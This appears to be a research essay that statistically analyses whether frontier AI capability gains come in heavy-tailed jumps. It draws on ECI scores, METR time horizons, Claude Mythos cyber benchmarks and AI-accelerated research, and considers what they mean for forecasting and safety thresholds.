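The calculations below apply the tail methods to these 16 steps, but only as an illustration. They treat the scores as exact and the steps as independent, and neither assumption is true.

The mean excess, which is the average amount by which steps above a cut-off exceed it, is 3.1 points at a cut-off of zero, 2.9 at one point, 3.1 at two, 2.5 at three and 2.2 at four. It falls overall, whereas it should rise with the cut-off if the tail is heavy. The largest step was 8.7 points, below the average maximum of 10.6 for 16 steps drawn from an exponential distribution with the same mean.

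Hill's estimate of the tail index does not stabilize as more steps are included. It is 3.4 with the two largest steps, 2.5 with the largest five and 1.1 with the largest eight. The 95 percent interval for the five-step estimate is 0.3 to 4.7, which includes both power laws with an infinite mean and fairly mild ones.

An exponential distribution fits the eight steps above two points better than a power law does, with a likelihood ratio of 11 to 1. Raising the cut-off to 2.7 points, the size of the smallest of the eight, reduces the ratio to 3 to 1. Because such a small change in the cut-off changes the ratio this much, the result is only weak evidence for the exponential.

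A generalized Pareto fit to the same eight steps has no sensible best estimate, because the likelihood keeps increasing as the assumed maximum approaches the largest step in the data. Treating all 16 steps as the tail gives a shape of −0.46, which would mean that no step can exceed 10.2 points. But a standard likelihood test at the 95 percent level does not reject an exponential tail, which has a shape of zero, or heavier tails up to a shape of about 0.3, which is equivalent to a power law with an index of about 3.3.

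| Fit to the 16 steps | Chance of a step above 10 points | Chance of a step above 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit (shape −0.46) | 0.02% | 0 |
| Exponential (shape 0) | 4.1% | 0.17% |
| Heaviest tail not rejected (shape 0.3) | 8% | 2% |

All three fits are compatible with the record, but their estimates of how often a 20-point step will happen range from never to once in 50 records.

Even if a forecaster assumes exponential steps, the estimated chance of a step above ten points depends on which steps are included. The 95 percent interval for the true average step is 2.0 to 5.5 points, which implies a chance between 0.7 and 16 percent. The predictive formula that allows for this uncertainty gives 5.4 percent. It gives 2.6 percent if the forecaster drops the steps up to and including GPT-4, and 1.5 percent if the forecaster uses only the 17 later steps in the September 2026 data, which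 average 2.1 points. The last figure is the best guide to the next model because it comes from the most recent and best-measured records.

### The same period in doublings

Time horizons offer a partly independent check. Epoch AI also lists METR's horizons up to Claude Opus 4.5, apparently from METR's original task suite. From GPT-4 on, these models set the records:

| New record | Released | Time horizon in minutes | Step in doublings |
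|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 5.4 | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | Nov 2023 | 8.6 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | 18.7 | 1.13 |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | 22.2 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | Oct 2024 | 29.6 | 0.41 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 39.2 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 56.1 | 0.52 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 91.3 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 110.1 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 113.7 | 0.05 |
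| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 137.3 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 161.8 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 288.9 | 0.84 |

The twelve steps average 0.48 doublings. Their mean excess falls from 0.48 at a cut-off of zero to 0.27 at a cut-off of half a doubling, so they again show no sign of a heavy tail on this scale. If the steps are exponentially distributed, the ratio of each record horizon to the previous one follows a power law with an index of about 3. Under the same assumption, and allowing for uncertainty about the average, the next record has a 1.7 percent chance of being at least five times the current one.

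Adding the two earlier steps lowers Hill's estimate, based on the four largest steps, from 2.2 to 1.1. GPT-3's horizon was 1.9 doublings above GPT-2's, and GPT-4's was 5.2 doublings above GPT-3's, the largest step in the record. But GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3, and the step would be smaller if the list contained the models in between. It does contain a version of GPT-3.5, with a horizon of 0.6 minutes, but dates it to September 2023, after GPT-4. Using the ECI data's March 2022 date for GPT-3.5 would split the jump into steps of 2.0 and 3.2 doublings.

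The largest jumps on the two scales also came from different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 made the two largest steps in time horizon since GPT-4, but neither set a record on the ECI. o1 made the largest ECI step since GPT-4, but it added 0.41 doublings to the time horizon, which is below average. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, at which Claude models tend to be strong, so part of the difference probably reflects real specialisation. Measurement error would explain the rest. A large advance in general capability should be visible on both scales, and no model since GPT-4 has made an outstanding step on both.

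### One step in detail

The estimated horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. That step, 1.3 doublings, would be the largest since GPT-4. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if Opus 4.5's horizon were exactly 5 hours, the step could be anywhere from 0.1 to 3.7 doublings.

Opus 4.5's horizon was almost as uncertain, with an interval in Epoch AI's table from under two hours to more than 20. METR gave both models mostly the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared, and the step between them is less uncertain than it would be if the errors were independent. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released between the two, set a record of about six and a half hours, and Opus 4.6's horizon was about 0.9 doublings above that.

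METR tested how much its own choices affected the result. Most of its tasks are private, but the instructions and solutions for 34 are public. Without those 34 tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while other models' horizons generally change by only 5 to 10 percent. If Opus 4.5's horizon stays at about five hours, the increase from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 shrinks from 1.3 doublings to 0.5.

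A handful of machine-learning research tasks account for almost all of that difference. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on one task, and from 25 or 50 percent to between 86 and 100 percent on three others. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and the scores seem legitimate. The tasks are optimisation problems, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Whether the model's general horizon made a record jump depends on whether these tasks belong in the suite.

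The curve that METR fits can also give a model a shorter time horizon for better performance. When METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50 percent at a longer task length.

Using other reasonable curves lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent. Correcting for noise in the human task times might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. Most of these changes lower the newest and highest horizons more than earlier ones, so METR's headline figures are more likely to overstate the latest jumps than to understate them.

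### Heavy tail, acceleration or noise?

A steady trend with measurement noise explains most of the steps in capability since April 2024. Deviations from the trend are no larger than errors in the scores would produce, the largest steps on one scale are not the largest on the other, and capability did not jump when developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning in 2025.

However, a single steady trend doesn't fit the whole period. There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, since the acceleration appears in three of Epoch AI's four measures and under several methods of analysis. The evidence for a second acceleration, since October 2025, is strong for Anthropic's internal index but weaker for the field as a whole.

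Accelerations have also mattered more than individual steps. A forecaster who kept using the old pace of 8.3 points a year after April 2024 would have been about seven points too low after twelve months, an error larger than any single step since GPT-4. That error would have built up over several releases, even if none of them looked unusual.

Nothing in the general record requires a heavy tail, whether progress is measured in ECI points or doublings. The strongest evidence for one is the initial rise in level from reasoning models, which Epoch AI's preferred fit treats as a one-off jump. If the estimate of about three points is right, that jump equalled between two and three months of progress at the new pace, or about four months at the old one. An exponential distribution routinely produces steps of that size.

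Readers who already thought heavy tails unlikely should find them slightly less likely after seeing these records, at least for general capability. The records are much weaker evidence about separate abilities. Ho and colleagues built their version of the index from 38 benchmarks, so a model could improve greatly on one or two of them while its overall score barely changed. Individual models can also stand out from the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did in 2026.

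## Large jumps in single domains and single models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to partner organisations that maintain important software, for defensive security work. In the model's system card, Anthropic described "a larger jump in capabilities than most previous model releases" and said it restricted access mainly because of the model's cyber skills. If any recent model made an extreme jump, it was most likely this one.

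### Distance from Anthropic's trend

Nine days later Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model. The system card for Opus 4.7 fits a straight line to the AECI scores of the eight Anthropic models, up to Opus 4.6, that each set a company record. The line rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above it, or five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 scored about 1 point above it, which is within the measurement error.

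Measurement error probably doesn't explain all of Mythos Preview's lead. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the highest-scoring version of Mythos Preview had an estimated score of 158.9, with a 95 percent interval of 156.2 to 162.8. Even a true score of 156.2 would be about three points above the line. But the line is also uncertain because it is based on only eight models, and few of Anthropic's benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

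Anthropic also expressed the jump as a change of pace. It split the record at an earlier model, fitted one line before the split and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this for three possible breakpoints, and the ratio came out anywhere between 1.86 and about 4.3:

| Breakpoint | Time until Mythos Preview | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
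|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 months | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratios differ so much because both fits spread the same lead over different lengths of time. If earlier models sit on the old line and only the newest is above it, then

new pace = old pace + lead / time since the breakpoint

With an old pace of 13.6 points a year and a lead of 5.8 points, a breakpoint two months back gives a new pace of about 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the old one. A breakpoint 4.4 months back gives about 29 points a year, or 2.2 times the old pace, and one month back gives six times. Anthropic's figures are further apart than this formula gives because real models don't sit exactly on the line, but the cause is the same. With one model above the trend, the ratio depends mostly on where the analyst puts the breakpoint, and it can't be used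 to forecast the future pace. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue.

### Does one jump reveal a heavy tail?

The line also gives a rough size for an ordinary step. Anthropic describes the trend as starting with Claude 3 Opus, which came out 23 months before Opus 4.6. At 13.6 points a year, the record rose by about 26 points in that time. If Claude 3 Opus was the first of the eight models, that rise took seven steps, averaging 3.7 points each.

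Mythos Preview came two months after Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 2.3 points in that time. If Opus 4.6 sat on the line, Mythos Preview's step was 8.1 points, the 2.3-point rise plus the 5.8 points by which it exceeded the line. That is a little over twice the average step.

An exponential distribution with a mean of 3.7 points gives an 11 percent chance of a step of at least 8.1 points. A power law with the same mean and a tail index of 2 gives 5 percent. An index of 1.5 gives 6 percent and an index of 3 gives 3 percent, both still well below the exponential. As in the earlier two-point examples, the exponential gives the higher chance because the step is only moderately large. In a record of eight steps, the chance of at least one this large is 62 percent under the exponential and 35 percent under the power law with an index of 2.

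So Mythos Preview's jump, which caused the most alarm in 2026, is if anything slight evidence for the lighter tail, with a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 to 1. If we use the predictive formula for exponential steps to allow for uncertainty about the average, the chance of such a jump under the exponential rises to 15 percent, which makes it even less remarkable. The power law gives a higher chance than the exponential only for steps above about 16 points, which is twice the size of Mythos Preview's and more than a year of progress at Anthropic's old pace.

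### Against other developers' models

Anthropic's line contains only its own models, so part of the jump could be Anthropic catching up with its competitors. *How good is Mythos?*, a May 2026 analysis, tested this by estimating where Mythos Preview would fall on the public ECI.

The analysis estimated a score of 160.35 from benchmarks that appeared in both Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's system card. That is about one month ahead of the trend for all developers, with a range of one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark and adding several others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. The analysis also put Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of Anthropic's own trend. Part of the difference comes from the starting point, because Opus 4.6 scored 155.2 on the public index but only about 152.5 on Anthropic's.

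The lead also depends on which date counts as the model's release. The analysis dated other models by their general release, but dated Mythos Preview by its announcement. Anthropic first made a model of this class generally available on June 9, as Claude Fable 5. Using that date for Mythos Preview's score would cut its lead over Anthropic's line from 5.8 points to about 3.5. But Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, so for risks inside the company, the jump came six weeks before the announcement.

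A government watching the public frontier therefore saw a small jump or none, while Anthropic saw a large one compared with its own earlier models.

### The jump in cyber capability

*How good is Mythos?* found an even smaller lead in cyber tests, with a median of 0.75 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a much larger lead. It used a modified version of the ECI's method to combine about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single scale, the Cyber-ECI. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

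The two analyses disagree partly because Mythos Preview had two versions. Some outside evaluators tested an early checkpoint, a copy saved before training was complete, and that version was very close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger. It completed the harder of two simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute in three of ten attempts, while no other model had completed it.

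The tests had also changed. The May analysis's strongest evidence against a large jump was CyberGym, on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent. Epoch AI suspected that models had reached the practical ceiling of that benchmark, because some of its problems are described too vaguely to be solved as intended. Newer, harder benchmarks, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, showed a large gap between the two models. A tester relying on the older benchmarks would have missed the jump until someone built a harder one.

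Epoch AI found clear evidence of a jump in developing exploits, which are working attacks on known software vulnerabilities, but less clear evidence of a jump in finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, so the rise may reflect a larger search as well as a better model. In curl, a heavily checked code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities, and that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area came more from raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

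### Partial progress and complete success

Later Claude models show how large a jump in cyber capability can look under a strict scoring rule. Anthropic reports the following results with safeguards off, and those for the most recent model come from its September system card. ExploitBench gives up to 16 points for progress towards an exploit and also counts complete successes. A separate test on the Firefox browser counts complete exploits in 250 attempts.

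| Model | Average ExploitBench points (of 16) | Complete ExploitBench exploits (of 410) | Complete Firefox exploits (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.6 | 2 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.8 | 132 | 221 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.1 | 99 | 131 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 12.6 | 222 | 245 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, average points rose by a factor of 1.8, but complete exploits rose by a factor of 50. Like other all-or-nothing scores, the count of complete exploits measures the harm more directly, but the average gives earlier warning. Opus 4.8 already earned a third of the available points, even though it almost never completed an exploit.

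Anthropic had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks and attributed the gain to general improvement. Opus 5's AECI score was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5's, but Mythos 5 completed far more of the Firefox exploits. A tester could not have determined from a general score which of the two was more dangerous in this domain.

Mythos Preview's cyber results were also not representative of all its abilities. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic repeated the test on identical hardware, Mythos Preview achieved an average speed-up of 61-fold, compared with 36-fold for the previous best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gain of 0.8 doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had made a larger gain, 1.3 doublings, when it raised the record from 6.6-fold to 16-fold.

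### The ARC-AGI records

The steepest recent rise in scores on a well-known benchmark is on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup. On the older ARC-AGI-2, the best score had risen from 3 percent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra.

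The ARC-AGI-3 rise is hard to convert to a general scale. Under the ECI's formula, going from 1 to 79 percent would take 29 points if ARC-AGI-3 had the same slope as the original ARC-AGI, or nearly two years of general progress in eight months. If its slope were three times as steep, the rise would take about ten points, which is what the frontier normally gains in eight months. Several generations of models also came out during those eight months, so the total doesn't give the size of any single jump.

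GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 30 points higher than the same model scored on the standard setup. This gain is an example of an elicitation gap, which is the difference between how well a model did on a test and how well it could do with better prompting, tools or further training. If a developer had tested one model on the standard setup and its successor on an adapted one, the gain from the setup would have looked like part of the capability jump.

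### Why averages move less than single domains

A general index behaves much like an average, so it dilutes large gains in a single domain. If one of ten equally weighted domains gains ten ECI points more than the rest, the average rises by one extra point, which is less than the measurement error in a typical score. A seven-month lead in cyber adds less than a month to the average lead if the other nine domains are on trend.

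Averaging also changes the tail. The figures below use the earlier exponential and power-law examples, both with a mean step of two points, and assume that ten domains move independently.

| Distribution of steps in each domain | Chance that one given domain gains more than 10 points | Chance that the ten-domain average does |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.67% | almost 0 |
| Power law (index 2) | 1.0% | about 0.15% |

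A ten-point gain is about five billion times rarer in the average of ten domains than in a single domain when steps are exponential, but only about seven times rarer when they follow the power law. Ten domains almost never all make large exponential steps at once. Under the power law, one domain can raise the average that much, though it would need to gain more than 80 points. Real domains partly move together, because a better general model improves on most of them, so averaging reduces large jumps less than these figures suggest.

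The lack of very large steps in the ECI record is therefore weak evidence that no single domain has made one.

### Picking the most striking benchmark

Public discussion of a new model tends to settle on its most impressive result, which exaggerates how much it has improved overall. If the steps on n benchmarks are independent and exponential with mean m, the largest one is on average

m · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

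With ten benchmarks, the largest step is 2.9 times the average. METR received scores on 212 benchmarks for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, and with that many the largest step would be 5.9 times the average, even with a light tail. The real multiple is smaller because related benchmarks produce fewer independent results, but someone who sees only the benchmark with the largest step could easily mistake it for a sign of a heavy tail.

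Noise alone can have the same effect. If a model is exactly on trend on all 20 benchmarks, but the error in each estimated lead has a standard deviation of three months, its largest estimated lead will average 5.6 months.

Mythos Preview's benchmark results varied in this way. *How good is Mythos?* put the model ten months ahead on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, but only three months ahead on the newer SWE-bench Pro and about one month ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The model was on trend on OSWorld, which tests computer use, and below the record on a test of web research.

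The ten-month lead is also one of the least trustworthy results. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had barely risen for nearly a year, so a given gain equalled many months of progress at that rate. OpenAI had found flaws in at least 16.4 percent of the problems, and Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the flawed ones to score 93.9 percent. Anthropic said memorised answers were not the main explanation for the improvement, but the analysis expressed doubt about this.

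Grading errors are especially likely to be among the most striking results. In an automated biosecurity test, Anthropic recorded seven successes out of ten for Claude Opus 4.8 and none for the more capable Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributed the zero mainly to a script that wrongly penalised a reasonable approach. On nine broader life-science evaluations, Opus 4.8 beat Mythos Preview once, tied once and did worse seven times.

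Epoch AI's choice of domain also involved selection, since it built the Cyber-ECI after Anthropic had drawn attention to the model's cyber skills. But the lower end of its interval is four months below the seven-month estimate, which implies a standard error of roughly 2.4 months on that side. The lead would then be nearly three standard errors above zero. Even if Epoch AI could have picked any of ten domains, measurement error alone would produce a lead that large in at least one of them only about 2 percent of the time.

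The largest jump matters to a developer with thresholds in several domains, even if it is unrepresentative. If a new model has an independent 2 percent chance of crossing each of five thresholds, it has nearly a 10 percent chance of crossing at least one. But the largest domain jump is not a measure of general progress, and the same domain may not jump again.

### Outlier or steeper trend?

Anthropic's later system cards can be used to check whether Mythos Preview started a faster trend. If it had, its successors should have moved further and further above the old trend line.

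Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 stayed on the old trend line. Claude Mythos 5, in June, was about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. Claude Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the line, level with Mythos 5. Anthropic called the evidence at that point inconclusive. By September, after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had concluded that the jump was probably a one-time event that had raised the trend line without changing its slope.

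The published scores support that conclusion, although not decisively. Anthropic re-estimates every score in each system card, so the safest comparisons are between models in the same card. In June, nine weeks after Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points above the best version of Preview. In September, twelve weeks after Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points above it. The gains total 4.9 points in 147 days, or about 12 points a year, slightly slower than the old pace of 13.6.

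At 28.8 points a year, the slower of the two accelerated paces in the table, the gain over those 147 days would have been 11.6 points. Mythos 5.1 would then be at about 168.7, just inside its 95 percent interval of 158.2 to 169.0. At the faster pace of 67.4 points a year, it would be above 184, which the data rule out.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, a period that includes the Mythos Preview jump. A one-time rise of 5.8 points would by itself make a year's gain about 1.4 times as large as usual, so the jump could account for part of METR's estimate but probably not all of it.

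Outside tests also suggested ordinary progress at first. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with roughly on-trend progress. But the tasks were too easy to measure the model's full ability, so the results are weak evidence against a larger jump.

METR's results for the next two models were more uneven. Mythos 5.1 did markedly better than earlier Claude models on a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR saw signs of an above-trend increase only on this task, and it thought Anthropic might have trained the models specifically for similar work. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level at open-ended research and at judging philosophical arguments. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, to be "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", again mainly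 because of the training contest.

AI capabilities in biology have so far advanced in smaller steps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an Anthropic exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5, an increase of 0.8 doublings. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz expects some future model to overcome these weaknesses and bring a sudden change, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's tests would reveal it in advance.

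## What produces large jumps and whether they can be foreseen

The capability records contain too few jumps to determine how heavy the tail is. The causes of jumps are separate evidence, because some can produce only moderate jumps while others have no obvious limit. The causes also differ in how much warning they give.

### Compute bought in lumps

Developers buy computing power in large blocks, so the compute used to train successive models can rise abruptly. Better algorithms have a similar effect to more compute. Researchers combine the two as effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. A method that halves the compute needed for a given result doubles effective compute.

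Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 ECI points. A model trained with twice the expected compute would then score 4.5 points above expectation. Suppose also that the increases in compute have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an increase by more than a factor of r is r^(−a). The chance of a step larger than x points is then

P(step > x) = 10^(−ax/15)

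A power law in compute purchases becomes an exponential distribution in ECI points, which has a light tail. The average step is 3.3 points if a is 2. Very large increases in compute are also expensive and hard to hide.

A large increase in training compute can still cause a large jump on a single benchmark. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi, a family of open models trained in the same way at different scales, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Scores stayed near zero until training compute reached about 10²² arithmetic operations, and the score was 25.9 percent at 10²³ operations.

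### A new training method

Reinforcement learning on written reasoning is the clearest recent example of a new method, and Epoch AI found that it brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend. After METR published its findings on Anthropic, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's pace did not increase until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If Anthropic adopted the same method a year later, its acceleration was much easier to foresee than OpenAI's.

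New methods could account for most of the largest jumps even if they are rare. Suppose that the sizes of steps between record-setting models follow exponential distributions, with an average of two points for 19 in 20 models and eight points for the one in 20 that uses a new method. The chance of a step above 20 points is then about 0.4 percent, and new methods account for 99 percent of that chance. Yet a history of 17 steps has a 42 percent chance of including no new method. The tail in this example is eventually exponential, but it would look heavy over any range a tester could observe. The eight-point average is invented, and AI developers have introduced too few major training methods for anyone to estimate the real one.

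### Better prompting, tools and fine-tuning

People can raise a model's measured capability after its release without training a new one. What the model has learned limits the possible gain, so the distribution of gains for any one model has an upper bound, but nobody knows what it is.

The largest gain also depends on how many people try. Suppose 1,000 teams each look for a better way to use a model, and their gains average half an ECI point. If the gains are exponentially distributed, the best team gains 3.7 points on average. If they follow a power law with an index of 2, the best team gains 14 points on average. A developer's own testers are only one of these teams, so their gain could be far below the best outside team's.

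Van Adrichem and colleagues gave the Delphi models a worked solution with half of its words hidden. With this help, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 percent, whereas models without it needed roughly a thousand times as much compute to score distinguishably above noise. A user who already knows much of a dangerous procedure could give a model similar help, although ordinary prompts don't reveal half the answer.

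### Many small gains that multiply

Most new models combine many modest improvements. Suppose a developer tries ten improvements, and each has an even chance of multiplying effective compute by 1.2 or doing nothing. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 15 points, the average gain is 5.9 points. All ten succeed in one model out of 1,024, and even then the gain is only 11.9 points.

When there are many such improvements, effective compute roughly follows a lognormal distribution because their effects multiply. On the ECI, their effects add, which produces a bell curve with a light tail. This holds only if the improvements succeed or fail independently. If all ten depended on the same software working, half of all models would gain nothing and the other half would gain 11.9 points. The largest possible step would be the same size but happen about 500 times as often.

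### AI that speeds up AI research

AI can also help researchers develop its successors. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. The 80 percent figure is an informed guess, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

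If AI caused the doubling in Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that training compute was still growing at its old rate, so algorithms had to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is unchanged, then

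speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour)

Labour would therefore have to speed up by a factor of four to nine. Cotra raised this to about ten because ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. The company also measured an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

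Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company with faster researchers has good reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli used a formula in which progress in algorithms is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of their combined effect. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by this figure gives AI a 44 percent share, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share is below half. But if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused the rest.

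This mechanism could produce a heavy tail even in ECI points. Suppose the number of times the pace of progress doubles over the next year is exponentially distributed, with an average of one half. The ratio of the new pace to the old one then follows a power law with an index of 2.9. If the pace starts at 15 points a year, it has a 1.8 percent chance of exceeding 60. At 60 points a year, models released the normal three months apart would differ by 15 points. If the average is one doubling instead, the chance of exceeding 60 rises to 14 percent and the index falls to 1.4.

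Whether the real process is this explosive depends on a feedback loop, which Davidson (2026) divides into three stages in *Updates from METR report*. Better models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The recent speed-up convinced Davidson that the first stage was much stronger than he had thought. It also counted against the view that a shortage of experiment compute would cancel the benefit of extra labour. But he still thinks such a shortage is plausible later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Either would weaken the loop and make the tail lighter.

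Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development should give at least some warning, because the pace would rise over several models before any single jump became enormous. Outsiders would miss that warning if the developer kept those models to itself.

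### Smooth training and abrupt release

A model that improves gradually during training can still surprise everyone outside the company when it is released. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, the model is within 4.5 points of its end-of-run score halfway through the training run, and within 0.7 points after nine tenths of it. Later reinforcement learning can add further gains, so a developer can't rely on compute alone to predict the final score, but can test the model along the way.

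There is little public evidence on intermediate versions. METR's graph of AECI scores includes a few unreleased Anthropic models, and dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two of them share dates with public models. These two are probably different checkpoints of those public models. Their scores differ from the public models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace.

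These internal models also change how abrupt Claude Mythos Preview looks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges that, with public models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress was a steady trend with a single step. He argues that the internal models rule this out because their scores fall along a steeper line. But dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. The internal scores are evidence that the pace increased, but they don't rule out a jump.

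Release dates can also hide a jump. OpenAI demonstrated o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, recalls that the demonstration's results went well beyond expectations, while the release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. The released o3 scored 4.5 ECI points above o1, which also came out in December 2024. If the demonstrated version was as capable as the released one, the frontier inside OpenAI rose by 4.5 points within weeks. The public record instead shows two smaller steps four months later, because Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before o3.

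### Forecast error and the size of the step

A large step is much less dangerous if the developer predicted it in time to prepare. The next model's score can be written as

score = forecast + forecast error

Suppose the current model scores 12 points below a threshold. If the developer expects the next model to gain eight points, that model will cross the threshold only if the forecast is more than four points too low. If the developer expects a gain of 15, it should start building safeguards before training begins. The margin therefore has to cover the forecast error, so two developers whose past models improved by the same amounts may need different margins if one forecasts better.

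Forecasts of the time horizon have been both too high and too low. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of less than 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than 40. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve in doublings, she gave only about a 1 percent chance to a horizon above 100 hours, yet by March she was predicting one. She changed her mind partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours.

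Because METR had changed the tasks, the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November can't be used to tell which of Cotra's forecasts was better. Taken literally, the figure is only 0.2 doublings above her January median and 1.9 doublings below her March revision. To learn from past errors, a tester needs a measure that stays the same long enough to score the forecasts.

Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific achievements and scored them in August, in *hurtling through 2026* (2026). She judged that milestones were arriving 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted, but the errors varied by subject. Mathematics was clearly ahead of her forecast, and several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Video and logistics were roughly on schedule, and AI was still far from able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. She had chosen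 milestones that were easy to specify, which tends to favour AI.

Greenblatt had thought scaled-up reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, which was 1.8 doublings above the actual figure. He suspected that the faster progress that year came from a one-time gain at o3 and predicted a doubling every 170 days from then on. Starting from GPT-5, that rate would have given about 15.5 hours by METR's November report, 0.8 doublings below the 27 hours reported there. The change of tasks makes this comparison uncertain too.

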